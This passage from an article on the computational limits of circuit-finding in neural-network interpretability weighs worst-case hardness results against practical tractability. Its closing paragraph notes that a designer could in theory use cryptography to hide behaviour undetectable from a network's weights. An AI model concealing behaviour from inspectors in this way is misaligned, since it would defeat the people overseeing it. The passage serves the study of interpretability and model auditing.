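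These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network, including networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle. A network that has learned to add or close brackets may be much easier to analyze. Programs routinely solve large practical cases of scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general. In ARC's 432-parameter network, the two neurons that track the maximum were easy to find because nearly all their other connections were close to zero. Nobody has proved that trained networks are typically easy to analyze, or that they are typically hard.

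Researchers also don't usually need the smallest circuit, and Gao and colleagues' search doesn't guarantee one. More importantly, both problems require only that a circuit produce the right output, so a perfect solution could still be one of Drori's misleading circuits or half of the XOR network.

A network's designer may also want to prevent anyone from finding a circuit. In theory, the designer could use cryptography to hide behaviour that nobody could feasibly discover from the weights, provided that certain standard mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.
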